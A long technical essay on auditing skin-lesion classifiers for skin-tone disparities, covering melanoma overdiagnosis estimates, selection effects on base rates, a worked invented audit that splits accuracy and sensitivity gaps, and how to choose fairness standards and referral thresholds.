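Suppose 1,000 lesions on dark skin include 60 cancers. If half of the cancers and half of the benign lesions reach the clinic, cancers still make up 6% of the lesions seen there. If half of the cancers but all of the benign lesions reach it, that share falls to 3%. But people who find it hard to see a dermatologist may go only when a lesion worries them. If 90% of the cancers and 30% of the benign lesions reach the clinic, the share rises to 16%. An auditor therefore needs to know which patients stay away, as well as how many.

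### Melanomas that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. US melanoma incidence rose from 8.8 per 100,000 in 1975 to 28.3 in 2023, according to SEER, while the death rate was about 2 per 100,000 in both years. Sunlight is unlikely to explain the whole rise. In Undark's *Debate over melanoma diagnosis* (2021), the dermatologist Adewole Adamson says that ultraviolet exposure roughly doubles the risk, so incidence would only have doubled even if nobody had been sunburnt in the 1970s and everybody was now.

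Better treatment could also keep deaths flat while real disease increases. Adamson, Suarez and Welch allowed for this in *Estimating Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Using Trends Among Black and White Patients* (2022) by using Black patients as a comparison group. Black patients had much less screening, and their recorded incidence hardly changed between 1975 and 2014, so the researchers took the fall in their death rate as a measure of improved care. They estimated how white patients' deaths would have changed without that improvement and treated the result as the real change in disease.

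The published ratios, each comparing 2014 with 1975, are enough to reproduce the estimates:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| White incidence | 4.01 | 5.97 |
| White deaths | 1.02 | 1.49 |
| Black deaths ÷ Black incidence | 0.76 / 1.21 = 0.63 | 0.72 / 1.17 = 0.62 |
| White deaths if care had not improved | 1.02 / 0.63 = 1.62 | 1.49 / 0.62 = 2.42 |
| Share of white melanomas overdiagnosed | (4.01 − 1.62) / 4.01 ≈ 60% | (5.97 − 2.42) / 5.97 ≈ 59% |

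Adamson and colleagues' own figures are 59% for women (95% confidence interval 45% to 70%) and 60% for men (32% to 75%). The method allows for a real increase in disease, which more than doubled in men.

Two oncologists quoted by The Hospitalist objected to the method. Anthony Olszanski questioned the use of Black patients as the control group. Jeffrey Weber argued that surgeons now cure many melanomas because doctors find them early, and that this is not overdiagnosis. The method's main weakness is therefore that it would count some cures as overdiagnoses if screening saved lives mostly among white patients, because their care would then have improved more than Black patients' care did.

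A fall in deaths per real case is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Without overdiagnosis, those deaths would have had to fall by about 75% among white patients, twice the fall among Black patients. Weber also credited new drugs that prevent relapse, but regulators approved those in 2017 and 2018, after the study period.

If early detection were preventing many deaths, we would expect less late-stage melanoma where doctors find more early-stage melanoma. In *Socioeconomic Influences on Melanoma Incidence Patterns by Stage in the US*, Lal, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied 829,391 white patients and found that richer counties had more early-stage melanoma but no less late-stage melanoma. *Association of UV Radiation Exposure, Diagnostic Scrutiny, and Melanoma Incidence* reports that, among white residents of 727 counties, melanoma incidence was correlated with household income (0.43)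 but hardly at all with melanoma deaths (0.09). For lung cancer, the correlation between incidence and deaths was 0.96. County averages may not reflect individuals, but both results are easier to explain if much of the extra melanoma diagnosed in richer counties is harmless.

Adamson told Dermatology Times that the need to use Black Americans as an external standard had limited the 2022 study. *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA*, by Adamson, Naik and colleagues, avoids this by comparing white Americans' lifetime risk of a melanoma diagnosis in 1975 and 2018, adjusting for longer lives and changes in risk factors. The risk rose from 3.2% to 6.4% for men and from 1.6% to 4.5% for women. Treating the excess as overdiagnosis means that 49.7% of men's melanoma diagnoses in 2018 and 64.6% of women's were overdiagnoses. Any real increase in risk that the adjustment missed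 would be wrongly counted as overdiagnosis. Other estimates range from 29% to 60%, according to a review of 28 studies cited in *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands*.

For melanoma in situ, which is confined to the top layer of the skin, the second study's estimates were 89.4% in men and 85.4% in women. An auditor should therefore check whether a test set counts in situ melanomas as malignant, and report the results with and without them. The auditor can't relabel individual photographs because, as a dermatologist writing in Dermatology Times (2024) says, nobody can tell before removal which melanomas will spread. Long survival after diagnosis doesn't show that a melanoma was harmless either, because surgeons usually remove the tumor, which can cure the patient. Surgery could therefore explain a result that *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* calls direct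 evidence of overdiagnosis, that none of almost 1,000 younger patients with thin melanomas died of the disease within seven years.

### Which part of the difference is biological

Overdiagnosis on this scale would not remove the difference between the groups. If 60% of white patients' melanomas were overdiagnoses and none of Black patients' were, a thirtyfold difference in incidence would shrink to twelvefold. It would shrink a little less if some Black patients' melanomas were also overdiagnoses, and *Incidence of melanoma in situ among racial and ethnic minorities* suggests that closer surveillance is causing some overdiagnosis in every group.

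The best evidence for a biological difference comes from comparing types of melanoma. The ratios below follow from the US rates for 1992 to 2011 in *Racial differences in six major subtypes of melanoma* (Wang, Zhao and Ma, 2016).

| New cases per 100,000 a year | White | Black | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial spreading | 9.05 | 0.15 | 60 |
| Lentigo maligna | 1.87 | 0.02 | about 90 |
| Nodular | 1.80 | 0.06 | 30 |
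| Acral lentiginous | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.1 |

(White here means non-Hispanic white.)

Acral melanoma is the one type in the table with nearly equal rates. According to *Acral Melanoma in Skin of Color*, ultraviolet light does not cause it, so melanin would give little protection against it. Poor access to doctors should hide acral melanomas just as it hides other types, so it can't easily explain a sixtyfold difference in one type and almost none in acral melanoma. Nodular melanoma is evidence that overdiagnosis isn't the whole explanation. It grows downward quickly from the start, so few cases are likely to be harmless, yet it is about 30 times as common in white people.

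The comparison is incomplete because the registries list no specific type for most melanomas in Black patients. Some of those are probably acral, so the true acral rate could be higher in Black people than in white people. That would not weaken the case that melanin protects against the other types.

It is therefore well established that darker skin greatly lowers the risk of melanomas caused by sunlight. The exact size of the reduction is not established, and even an exact figure would not show what share of the lesions photographed at a particular clinic are malignant.

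### Two causes that produce the same data

Jones and colleagues argue that an auditor can't work out from a dataset alone why a disease is rarer in one group. They call a prevalence disparity fair if it reflects a real difference in disease that a model ought to use. For example, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans should take the patient's age into account. They call a disparity unfair if it has a cause such as unequal access to care, which in their skin-lesion example can link race to biopsy results even if the disease is equally common in every group.

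Suppose that 20% of a clinic's lesions on light skin are malignant, and that its data for dark skin contain 20 cancers and 480 benign lesions, or 4%. Here are two ways that could happen:

| Lesions on dark skin | Cancer is rarer | Patients with cancer stay away |
|---|---|---|
| In the community | 20 malignant, 480 benign | 120 malignant, 480 benign |
| True malignant share | 4% | 20% |
| Cancers that reach the clinic | 20 of 20 | 20 of 120 |
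| Benign lesions that reach the clinic | 480 of 480 | 480 of 480 |
| In the data | 20 malignant, 480 benign | 20 malignant, 480 benign |

If the 20 cancers that reach the clinic in the second case are typical of the 120, both columns have the same images, skin tones and diagnoses. Any statistic calculated from them is therefore also the same, including ROC-AUC, calibration and every weighted comparison. More data from the same clinic would only make the 4% estimate more precise.

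The two explanations call for different responses, though. If cancer is rarer on dark skin, a lesion that a calibrated model scores at 10% has a 10% risk. If patients with cancer stay away, the same score means a 40% risk for lesions in the community, because the true odds are six times the recorded odds. Raising all the scores on dark skin would correct a dangerous error in the second case but cause many needless biopsies in the first.

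Pfohl and colleagues show that an optimal model trained on such selected data, with the group as an input, remains calibrated for the whole population if selection depends only on the group or only on what the image shows. Calibration is no longer guaranteed when selection depends on both the group and the diagnosis, as it does in the second column. A test set from the same clinic wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is missing the same patients.

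The argument seems correct to me, but it applies only to the cases in the dataset. The cancers that reach a clinic may not be typical. If patients with poor access arrive late, the tumors photographed on dark skin will be larger. Larger tumors would therefore suggest an access problem but not prove one, since a faster-growing type of cancer could also produce them. Records of insurance or distance from the clinic would help more. If the share of lesions on dark skin that were malignant depended heavily on how far patients had to travel, access would be a likely cause, provided that true risk doesn't also vary with distance.

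An auditor does not have to choose one cause. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real datasets may contain both fair and unfair pathways, and melanoma datasets almost certainly do. They suggest distinguishing the two by asking whether there is a known biological mechanism and whether the disparity would persist in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. If the tool were a free phone app that reached everyone, melanin would still protect people with darker skin, but poor access would no longer cause a shortage of cancer patients.

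### Evidence from outside the dataset

A population registry can show how many cancers the clinic never saw. In the example, the registry for the clinic's area would list 20 cancers on dark skin if cancer is rarer on dark skin, and up to 120 if patients are going elsewhere. The auditor would compare what share of each group's registered cancers appears in the clinic's data. But a registry doesn't count benign lesions or undiagnosed cancers, and it usually records race instead of skin tone.

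Stage at diagnosis and mortality help account for cancers that registries miss or overcount. The table uses an overall white-to-Black incidence ratio of 30 and breaks it down by stage, using the shares Culp and Lunsford found for 2011 to 2015. The in situ melanoma ratio comes from Wang and colleagues, and the mortality ratio comes from the National Cancer Institute's *Melanoma of the Skin (Invasive)*.

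| | White rate ÷ Black rate |
|---|---|
| In situ | 57 |
| Localized | about 43 |
| Regional | 15 |
| Distant | about 9 |
| Deaths | 8 |

The white-to-Black ratio falls steadily as the disease gets more serious. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern by adding harmless early melanomas to the count for white patients. Late diagnosis in Black patients would also produce it, because more of their cancers would be recorded at later stages instead of early ones. The table can't show how much each contributes.

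Both errors probably make the overall ratio of 30 too high. The ratio of 8 for deaths is probably too low as a measure of how common serious disease is, because Black patients with melanoma are more likely to die of it. *A multiscale geospatial analysis integrating explainable machine learning* also links melanoma deaths mainly to late diagnosis and deprivation, so the death rate reflects more than biology. The true ratio for serious melanoma is therefore likely between 8 and 30. Melanoma would still be much rarer in Black people at either end of that range, but an auditor's base rate would differ greatly depending on which end was used.

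The most direct check would be to follow up every lesion in a sample. Following up every patient at a clinic catches cancers that the doctors missed, but it leaves out people who never came. To include them, researchers would have to invite a random sample of people with light and dark skin, photograph every lesion of the relevant kind, biopsy the suspicious ones and re-examine the rest later. If both groups accepted the invitation equally often, neither access nor screening could explain a difference in the share of lesions that were malignant, because everyone would have been examined in the same way.

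Even this design would not show which melanomas are harmless, because doctors would remove them all. It would probably also find more of the harmless ones. *As Skin Cancer Screening Increases, Clinicians Find More Thin Melanomas* (Becze, 2022) describes a study of 595,799 patients in which screening was associated with more diagnoses of in situ melanoma. The sample would also have to be very large, because melanoma is so rare on dark skin. Most auditors will have to rely on registry, stage and mortality data, and test how much their conclusions depend on the recorded rates.

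### What wrong rates do to a model

Here is such a test with invented figures. A clinic's data contain 1,000 lesions on light skin, of which 200 (20%) are malignant, and 1,000 on dark skin, of which 40 (4%) are. The auditor has reason to think that 50 of the 200 cancers on light skin were overdiagnoses, which leaves 150 harmful ones, or 15% of the lesions. The auditor also estimates that 21 people with cancer on dark skin never reached the clinic. Adding them gives 61 cancers among 1,021 lesions, or about 6%. The ratio of the light-skin rate to the dark-skin rate falls from 5 to about 2.5.

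Suppose a model has learned the recorded rates, can tell skin tone from the image and is perfectly calibrated on the clinic's data. If harmless melanomas look like harmful ones, a quarter of the risk it assigns to any lesion on light skin is the risk of a harmless melanoma, so the score should be multiplied by 0.75. On dark skin, counting the missing patients raises the number of cancers by about half without changing the number of benign lesions, so the odds should be multiplied by about 1.53.

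| Model's score | Corrected risk on light skin | Corrected risk on dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| 20% | 15% | 28% |
| 50% | 38% | 61% |

A lesion scored 10% on dark skin therefore has almost twice the real risk of one scored 10% on light skin. To flag every lesion with at least a 10% risk of harmful cancer, a clinic would have to flag scores above 13.3% on light skin and above 6.8% on dark skin.

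The effect on sensitivity depends on how well the model separates cancers from benign lesions. With the same idealized score distributions as in the earlier example of a model that uses skin tone, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.92, the results are:

| Sensitivity when flagging at 10% risk | Light skin | Dark skin | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rates | 92.0% | 69.5% | 22.5 |
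| Corrected rates | 89.3% | 76.5% | 12.8 |

More than 40% of the gap comes from errors in the recorded rates. On dark skin, correcting them would let the classifier catch about four more of the 61 cancers, but it would also flag about 31 more benign lesions, which is still within the clinic's 10% rule. The other 12.8 points come from the difference in prevalence that remains after the correction.

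The corrections are guesses, so the auditor should try others, including some in the opposite direction. If the people who stayed away had 1,000 benign lesions and no cancers, the true share on dark skin would be 2%, and the model's scores there would be too high. The auditor can also work out how wrong the records would have to be for the prevalence explanation to fail completely. About 129 cancers, more than three for each one recorded, would have to be missing from the data for the malignant share on dark skin to equal the corrected 15% on light skin. The auditor can then check the local registry for signs of that many missing cases.

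## One audit worked through with numbers

The classifier and results in this section are invented. An auditor tests the classifier on 2,000 lesions on lighter skin and 2,000 on darker skin, one per patient, from consecutive patients at one hospital. Staff measure skin tone with a colorimeter when they photograph the lesion. Every diagnosis comes from a biopsy or from follow-up long enough to catch a missed cancer.

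Using one hospital and one lesion per patient avoids two kinds of false alarm found in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. When the researchers pooled several hospitals, 40 of 117 chest X-ray models had a significant difference in ROC-AUC between racial groups, but none did within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. They also shuffled the race labels among patients, so any difference was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent found a significant difference in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that kept each patient's images together.

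| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions | 400 (20%) | 80 (4%) |
| Malignant lesions flagged | 340 | 48 |
| Benign lesions | 1,600 | 1,920 |
| Benign lesions cleared | 1,280 | 1,498 |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.810 | 0.773 |

Accuracy is 3.7 percentage points lower on darker skin. The developer replies that cancer is five times rarer there.

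### Splitting the accuracy gap

Accuracy depends on the base rate p, sensitivity and specificity, so the gap has three parts:

prevalence part = (difference in p) × average of (sensitivity − specificity)

sensitivity part = (difference in sensitivity) × average of p

specificity part = (difference in specificity) × average of (1 − p)

Each difference is the value for lighter skin minus the value for darker skin, and each average is the mean of the two groups' values. The prevalence part is 0.16 × (−0.065), or −1.0 percentage points. The sensitivity part is 0.25 × 0.12, or +3.0 points, and the specificity part is 0.02 × 0.88, or +1.8 points. Before rounding, the three parts add up exactly to the gap.

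The negative sign means that unequal prevalence hides part of the gap. But that depends on using averages. The auditor could instead ask what the gap would be if both groups had the base rate of darker skin, or if both had the base rate of lighter skin:

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Group averages | Both groups at 4% | Both groups at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | −1.0 | +0.8 | −2.9 |
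| Sensitivity | +3.0 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| Specificity | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

If only 4% of lesions on lighter skin were malignant, accuracy there would fall from 0.810 to 0.802, narrowing the gap by 0.8 percentage points. If 20% of lesions on darker skin were malignant, accuracy there would fall from 0.773 to 0.744, widening the gap by 2.9 percentage points. The gap moves in opposite directions because sensitivity is higher than specificity on lighter skin but lower than specificity on darker skin.

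This is a known weakness of such calculations. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared death rates of men and women in intensive care in 139 subsets of one dataset. They split each difference into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and an unexplained part, first with one sex as the reference and then with the other. Switching the reference changed the sign of at least one part in 27 subsets with ordinary linear regression, and in 76 with the most complex model they tried. They recommend always reporting both versions and warn that an average can hide the disagreement.

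The developer's explanation still fails despite the disagreement, because even in the version that favors it most, prevalence accounts for only 0.8 of the 3.7 points. Errors in the recorded rates would also make little difference. If the true base rate on darker skin were 6%, the averaged prevalence part would be −0.9 instead of −1.0.

The developer would have a better case if the complaint were about precision, which is 52% on lighter skin and 10% on darker skin. The difference in prevalence explains 73% to 88% of that gap, depending on which group's error rates the auditor holds fixed.

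### Checking the fall in sensitivity

A 25-point fall in sensitivity costs only about three points of accuracy, because so few of the lesions are malignant. It matters far more to patients. The classifier misses 15% of cancers on lighter skin and 40% on darker skin. A 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 80) = 0.25 ± 0.11

The true difference is therefore probably between 0.14 and 0.36. About 90% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) comes from the 80 cancers on darker skin.

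Auditors who compare many groups will find some differences by chance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) handles this with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The p-value here is about 0.0000002, so the difference would remain significant after correcting for a hundred comparisons.

A shifted cut-off alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, but both are lower on darker skin. If the classifier separated cancers from benign lesions equally well in both groups, and only the cut-off had moved far enough to reduce sensitivity to 0.60, specificity would be about 0.95 instead of 0.78. The fall in specificity is uncertain, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05, but even the low end allows a rise of only 0.01, much less than a shift requires.

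The distance between the average malignant and benign scores, estimated from sensitivity and specificity as before, is 1.88 standard deviations on lighter skin and 1.03 on darker skin. The ROC-AUC, calculated from the raw scores, is 0.91 on lighter skin and 0.77 on darker skin. A shifted cut-off can't be the whole explanation, so the auditor looks at which cancers the classifier misses.

### Adjusting for body site

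*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) recommends working in this order, first splitting a gap into broad parts and then asking which variables are behind each part. The broad split gives a developer few clues about what to fix. Here the auditor divides the cancers by body site:

| Malignant lesions flagged | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Palms, soles and nails | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 18 of 40 (0.45) |
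| Elsewhere | 330 of 380 (0.868) | 30 of 40 (0.75) |
| All sites | 340 of 400 (0.85) | 48 of 80 (0.60) |

Palms, soles and nails account for 5% of the cancers on lighter skin and 50% on darker skin. The 50% figure is plausible for melanoma. *Clinical Characteristics and Special Considerations in the Management of Rare Melanoma Subtypes* puts the acral share at 33% to 36% in Black patients, while *Acral Melanoma in Skin of Color* gives 55% to 65% for patients of color. The invented classifier does worse at these sites than ADAE did in the German hospital study, where Heinlein and colleagues found that it flagged 17 of 19 acral melanomas.

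The site labels have to be specific enough to separate a melanoma on the sole from one on the shin. Culp and Lunsford found that 48% of melanomas in Black Americans were on the lower extremities, but that category includes legs and feet, so an auditor who used it would group the two together.

To remove the effect of site, the auditor applies the site mix of lighter skin to the sensitivities on darker skin:

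0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.735

Sensitivity on darker skin rises from 0.60 to 0.735 with the site mix of lighter skin, so the site mix accounts for 0.135 of the 0.25 drop and 0.115 remains. In the other direction, sensitivity on lighter skin would be 0.684 with the site mix of darker skin, so the site mix accounts for 0.166 and 0.084 remains. The site mix therefore explains between 54% and 66% of the drop.

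Lesion site explains so much of the gap both because the mix of sites differs between the groups and because the classifier does badly on palms, soles and nails. If these sites supplied 5% of the cancers in both groups, cancers there would be just as hard to classify but would explain none of the gap. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same distinction. For example, a characteristic can strongly predict poverty without explaining why the poverty rate differs between two years, if the population's makeup has barely changed.

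Of the 32 cancers the classifier misses on darker skin, 22 are on palms, soles or nails. These 22 barely affect the weighted figure, because those sites have a weight of only 5%.

### How uncertain the remainder is

The remaining 0.115 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.25. With body site equal, the classifier might be no worse on darker skin, or it might miss another quarter of the cancers. Nearly all of the estimate comes from sites other than palms, soles and nails, where the auditor has only 40 cancers on darker skin. The part due to site mix is clearer, with an interval from about 0.04 to 0.23 if the auditor treats the mix itself as known.

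The remainder of 0.084 calculated with the site mix of darker skin is even less certain (−0.07 to 0.23), because it relies heavily on the 20 cancers on the palms, soles and nails of patients with lighter skin.

Although the interval includes zero, it would be wrong to report that the adjustment removed the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a difference unresolved and reporting it with its interval, the number of cases and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. In its simulations, the same built-in gap of 0.15 was certified in about 9% of runs when the group-size parameter was 5, and in about 95% when it was 120. The invented audit has an 80% chance of detecting a remaining gap of about 0.19, so it could easily miss one of 0.115.

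The auditor needs more cancers to tell whether sensitivity differs by skin tone. If the true sensitivities away from palms, soles and nails are 0.868 on lighter skin and 0.75 on darker skin, the auditor needs about 126 such cancers on darker skin for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These cancers make up 2% of lesions on darker skin, so a consecutive sample would have to contain about 6,300 lesions on darker skin. Searching the hospital's pathology records for these cancers would be quicker.

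### The next retraining experiment

While the auditor looks for more cancers, the developer can test whether a shortage of training images caused the remaining gap. A suitable design comes from *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, in which Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models on sets of a fixed size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

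The developer could train models on sets of 2,000 images in which darker skin makes up 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the images. The images should come from sites other than palms, soles and nails, since almost all of the remainder arises there. Within each set, the share of malignant lesions should be the same for both skin tones, so that skin tone doesn't predict cancer. All models should be compared at the same specificity, so that a lower cut-off isn't mistaken for an improvement.

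If sensitivity on darker skin rises from 0.75 toward 0.87 as the share of training images showing darker skin increases, that would suggest the classifier had too few of those images. If sensitivity on lighter skin falls at the same time, the developer should add images of darker skin to the full training set instead of swapping them for images of lighter skin.

If sensitivity stays flat, the training mix probably isn't the cause. Alloula and colleagues found this for several groups, including some that were rare in the original training data and some on which the model did badly. On chest X-rays, a model did equally well on older patients whether or not its further training included any. But on HAM10000, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. So the fact that a group is rare in an archive is weak evidence that more images of it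 would help.

A flat result leaves two main explanations, which *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) separates. The model may be too simple to fit both groups well, in which case a more flexible model trained on the same images should do better. Or the images may not contain enough information to tell the lesions apart. Then no model could close the gap without worsening the other group's results, and the developer would need more information, such as a dermoscopic image or the lesion's history. Chen and colleagues warn that the limit of performance is hard to estimate from samples of practical size, so if one larger model did no better, that would not prove the information is missing.

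The auditor's 40 cancers may be too few to show a statistically significant improvement even if retraining works. The original classifier misses ten of them. If a retrained model caught five of those ten and still caught the other 30, its sensitivity would be 0.875, slightly above the figure for lighter skin, but the p-value for the improvement would be 0.06. The model would need to catch at least six of the ten to bring the p-value below 0.05.

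A second experiment should add new images of palms, soles and nails from patients of all skin tones, since most of the missed cancers on darker skin are there. Instead of adding new images, Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, repeated the acral images in their training set ten times, and ROC-AUC on acral lesions fell from 0.763 to 0.756. They suggested that separate datasets for melanoma subtypes may be unnecessary. But their training set had only ten acral melanomas, so the result is weak evidence about what new images would do.

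### The same audit with two other verdicts

The two new cases show how different classifier results could have changed the verdict. Both keep the same numbers of malignant and benign lesions and assume that body site makes no difference. Each pair gives the value for lighter skin first.

| | Original case | Prevalence only | Shifted cut-off only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.85, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.60 |
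| Specificity | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 0.810, 0.773 | 0.716, 0.679 | 0.810, 0.934 |
| Distance between average scores | 1.88, 1.03 | 1.72, 1.72 | 1.88, 1.88 |
| Prevalence part of the accuracy gap | −1.0 | +3.7 | −2.4 |
| Sensitivity part | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| Specificity part | +1.8 | 0 | −13.0 |

In the prevalence-only case, the accuracy gap is 3.7 points, as in the original. This time the developer is right that the whole gap comes from prevalence, because sensitivity and specificity are equal across the groups. If the auditor weights the lesions on darker skin so that 20% are malignant, accuracy there rises to 0.716 and the gap disappears. With 80 cancers, the auditor still can't rule out a difference in sensitivity of up to about seven points.

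Sutariya and Petersen (2025) report a similar result in *meval*. They trained a classifier on real skin-lesion images from ISIC 2020 and compared its performance across subgroups of patients and body sites. Accuracy differed significantly between subgroups, apparently mainly because their base rates differed, and no difference in ROC-AUC was significant.

In the cut-off case, the classifier misses as many cancers on darker skin as in the original case, but its accuracy is 12.4 points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin. An auditor who checked only accuracy would conclude that it favored patients with darker skin. The distance between average scores is the same in both groups, so the classifier distinguishes cancers from benign lesions equally well in both. The auditor should therefore check calibration and edit the skin around the lesions in the images, to find out whether the classifier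 treats darker skin as a sign of low risk, rather than start by retraining it on more images of darker skin.

This pattern is common in chest X-ray models. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found significant racial differences in false positive rates for 107 of the 117 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, but no significant differences in ROC-AUC. It suggests examining the threshold before retraining. Its tests on skin images found no significant difference by skin type in any measure, but they would probably have missed a ROC-AUC gap smaller than about 0.07.

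Lowering the invented classifier's threshold on darker skin until sensitivity reached 0.85 would catch another 20 of the 80 cancers. It would also flag another 284 benign lesions, so about 7% of the newly flagged lesions would be malignant.

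## Deciding whether the gap is unfair and what to do about it

An audit can show that a classifier misses more cancers on darker skin, and even why, without showing whether the gap is acceptable. If lesions on darker skin are harder to judge from a photograph, the extra missed cancers may be nobody's fault. But a hospital that knows about the gap and still lets the software clear those patients is choosing to accept the extra missed cancers.

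Keeling (2023), in *Algorithmic Bias, Generalist Models, and Clinical Medicine*, examines the usual philosophical account of bias in medical models, which treats bias as a measurable difference in performance between demographic groups and explains it by training data that underrepresent or misrepresent one of them. An auditor can apply that definition without knowing anyone's motives. But Keeling argues that reasonable people disagree about what good performance is. Someone who minds missed cancers more than false alarms will score models differently from someone who minds both equally, and the two may disagree about which models are biased. In the audit's shifted cut-off case, the person who minds both equally could cite accuracy and say that the classifier favored darker skin, while the person more concerned about missed cancers could cite the 40% it missed on darker skin.

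Keeling argues that such biases matter morally because a biased model used on a large scale can sustain or worsen existing inequities in healthcare. On this view, unequal performance is a reason to look at what happens to patients, and it matters more when the group the model serves badly already gets worse care.

### Four standards of fairness

The case for equal error rates is that a melanoma should have the same chance of being caught on any skin, and good calibration does little for a patient whose cancer the software missed. But when base rates differ, equal error rates generally conflict with calibration. They can also require far more needless referrals in one group, and a model that performs equally badly for every group can satisfy them.

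Doctors who act on the scores have good reason to prefer calibration within each group. If a score of 10% means the same chance of cancer in every group, a clinic can use one cut-off for all patients. But a calibrated model can still miss a far larger share of the cancers on darker skin, as in the earlier example.

A score can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Keeling describes a US model that selected patients for extra care using their health costs as a proxy for need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. A skin-lesion classifier calibrated to recorded diagnoses would have a similar fault if doctors missed cancers on darker skin.

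A third standard is the best achievable performance for each group. For Jones and Glocker, the fairest model is the one that would perform best without the unfair causes of difference. This standard doesn't require anyone's results to get worse, and it holds developers responsible only for what they could have fixed. Fine-tuning made DeepDerm, one of the classifiers in the Stanford study, much better on dark skin, so the original model failed this standard. However, nobody knows the highest score a model could reach, so a developer can always say that a model is near its limit. People also have to agree on which causes are unfair, and Jones and Glocker argue that this is an ethical assumption that can't be derived from the data.

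The last standard gives priority to groups with worse health. Google researchers' HEAL framework applies it by scoring a model on whether it performs better for groups with poorer health outcomes. The review *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports HEAL scores in dermatology of 92.1% for groups divided by sex and 0.0% for older adults with conditions other than cancer. The zero means only that the model's performance didn't favor older adults, and it could still have been useful for them.

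For melanoma, the group that deserves priority depends on which health outcome is used. Melanoma is more often fatal for Black patients, but white men have more than nine times as many melanoma deaths per 100,000 people as Black men. Survival seems the better measure for a classifier, because the software affects only people who already have a lesion to examine.

Best achievable performance is the standard to apply first, because a better model also makes the other conflicts less severe. In the idealized score model used earlier, finding 84% of cancers at a base rate of 1% means flagging 1,571 benign lesions for every 10,000 examined. If better training raised the ROC-AUC from 0.92 to 0.96, the number of benign lesions flagged would fall to about 660 at the same sensitivity.

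### How many referrals is one more cancer worth?

Until the model improves, someone has to choose a threshold. The table covers a hypothetical set of 10,000 lesions on darker skin, 100 of them malignant, scored by a calibrated classifier with a ROC-AUC of 0.92. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Flag lesions with a risk of at least | Cancers found | Benign lesions flagged | Extra benign lesions per extra cancer |
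|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 42 | 138 | – |
| 5% | 57 | 336 | 13 |
| 2% | 74 | 874 | 31 |
| 1% | 84 | 1,571 | 70 |

Raising the classifier's sensitivity on darker skin to the 84% it has on lighter skin requires lowering the cut-off from the common 10% to 1%. This adds an average of about 34 benign referrals for each extra cancer found. The number rises steeply, from about 13 for each of the first 15 extra cancers to about 70 for each of the last ten, so a clinic could reasonably choose a cut-off between 10% and 1%.

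Any cut-off implies a judgment about how bad a missed cancer is:

harm of a missed cancer / harm of a needless referral = (1 − cut-off) / cut-off

At a 10% cut-off the ratio is 9, and at 1% it is 99. If a missed cancer did twice as much harm on darker skin because doctors would find it later, the ratio of 9 would become 18 and the cut-off would fall to just over 5%. The clinic would then find about 56 of the 100 cancers. For this reason alone to justify the 1% cut-off, a miss would have to do 11 times as much harm.

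Late diagnosis is therefore a good argument for a lower cut-off on darker skin, but probably not for fully equal sensitivity. Nobody has measured the ratio directly. The survival figures imply that cancer kills about five times as large a share of Black patients within five years (30% against 6%), but they don't show how many of those deaths an earlier referral would have prevented. The harm from a miss also depends heavily on the delay that follows, because a patient who sees a dermatologist three months later loses less than one who joins a year-long waiting list.

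Existing practice gives a rough idea of how many referrals without cancer health systems accept. In the UK, about 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, or about 16 other referrals per cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) from NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on new treatments. A cut-off of 5% on darker skin would fit comfortably within that practice, but lowering a cut-off from 2% to 1% would need a special justification.

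US regulators accepted a specificity of 20.7% for DermaSensor, a handheld device that reads scattered light, because they judged a missed cancer much worse than a false alarm. In its main trial, 14% of lesions were malignant, and the device raised about five false alarms for each cancer it found, based on figures from Innolitics. If 1% of lesions were malignant, the same error rates would produce about 82 false alarms for each cancer found.

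People with darker skin should have a say in this choice, because they bear the harm of both the missed cancers and the needless biopsies. The dermatologists who have to see the extra patients should also have a say, as should the health service, because those appointments delay other people's. A developer shouldn't make the choice alone by setting a default.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

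| Cause of the gap | Remedy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training images of darker skin | Collect more and retrain | Cancers are scarce, and new images may all come from one hospital |
| Predicted risks that are wrong on darker skin | Recalibrate for that group | The recorded base rate may be wrong |
| A shifted cut-off | A separate threshold, or a doctor's review of cleared lesions | More needless referrals, and staff must record skin tone |
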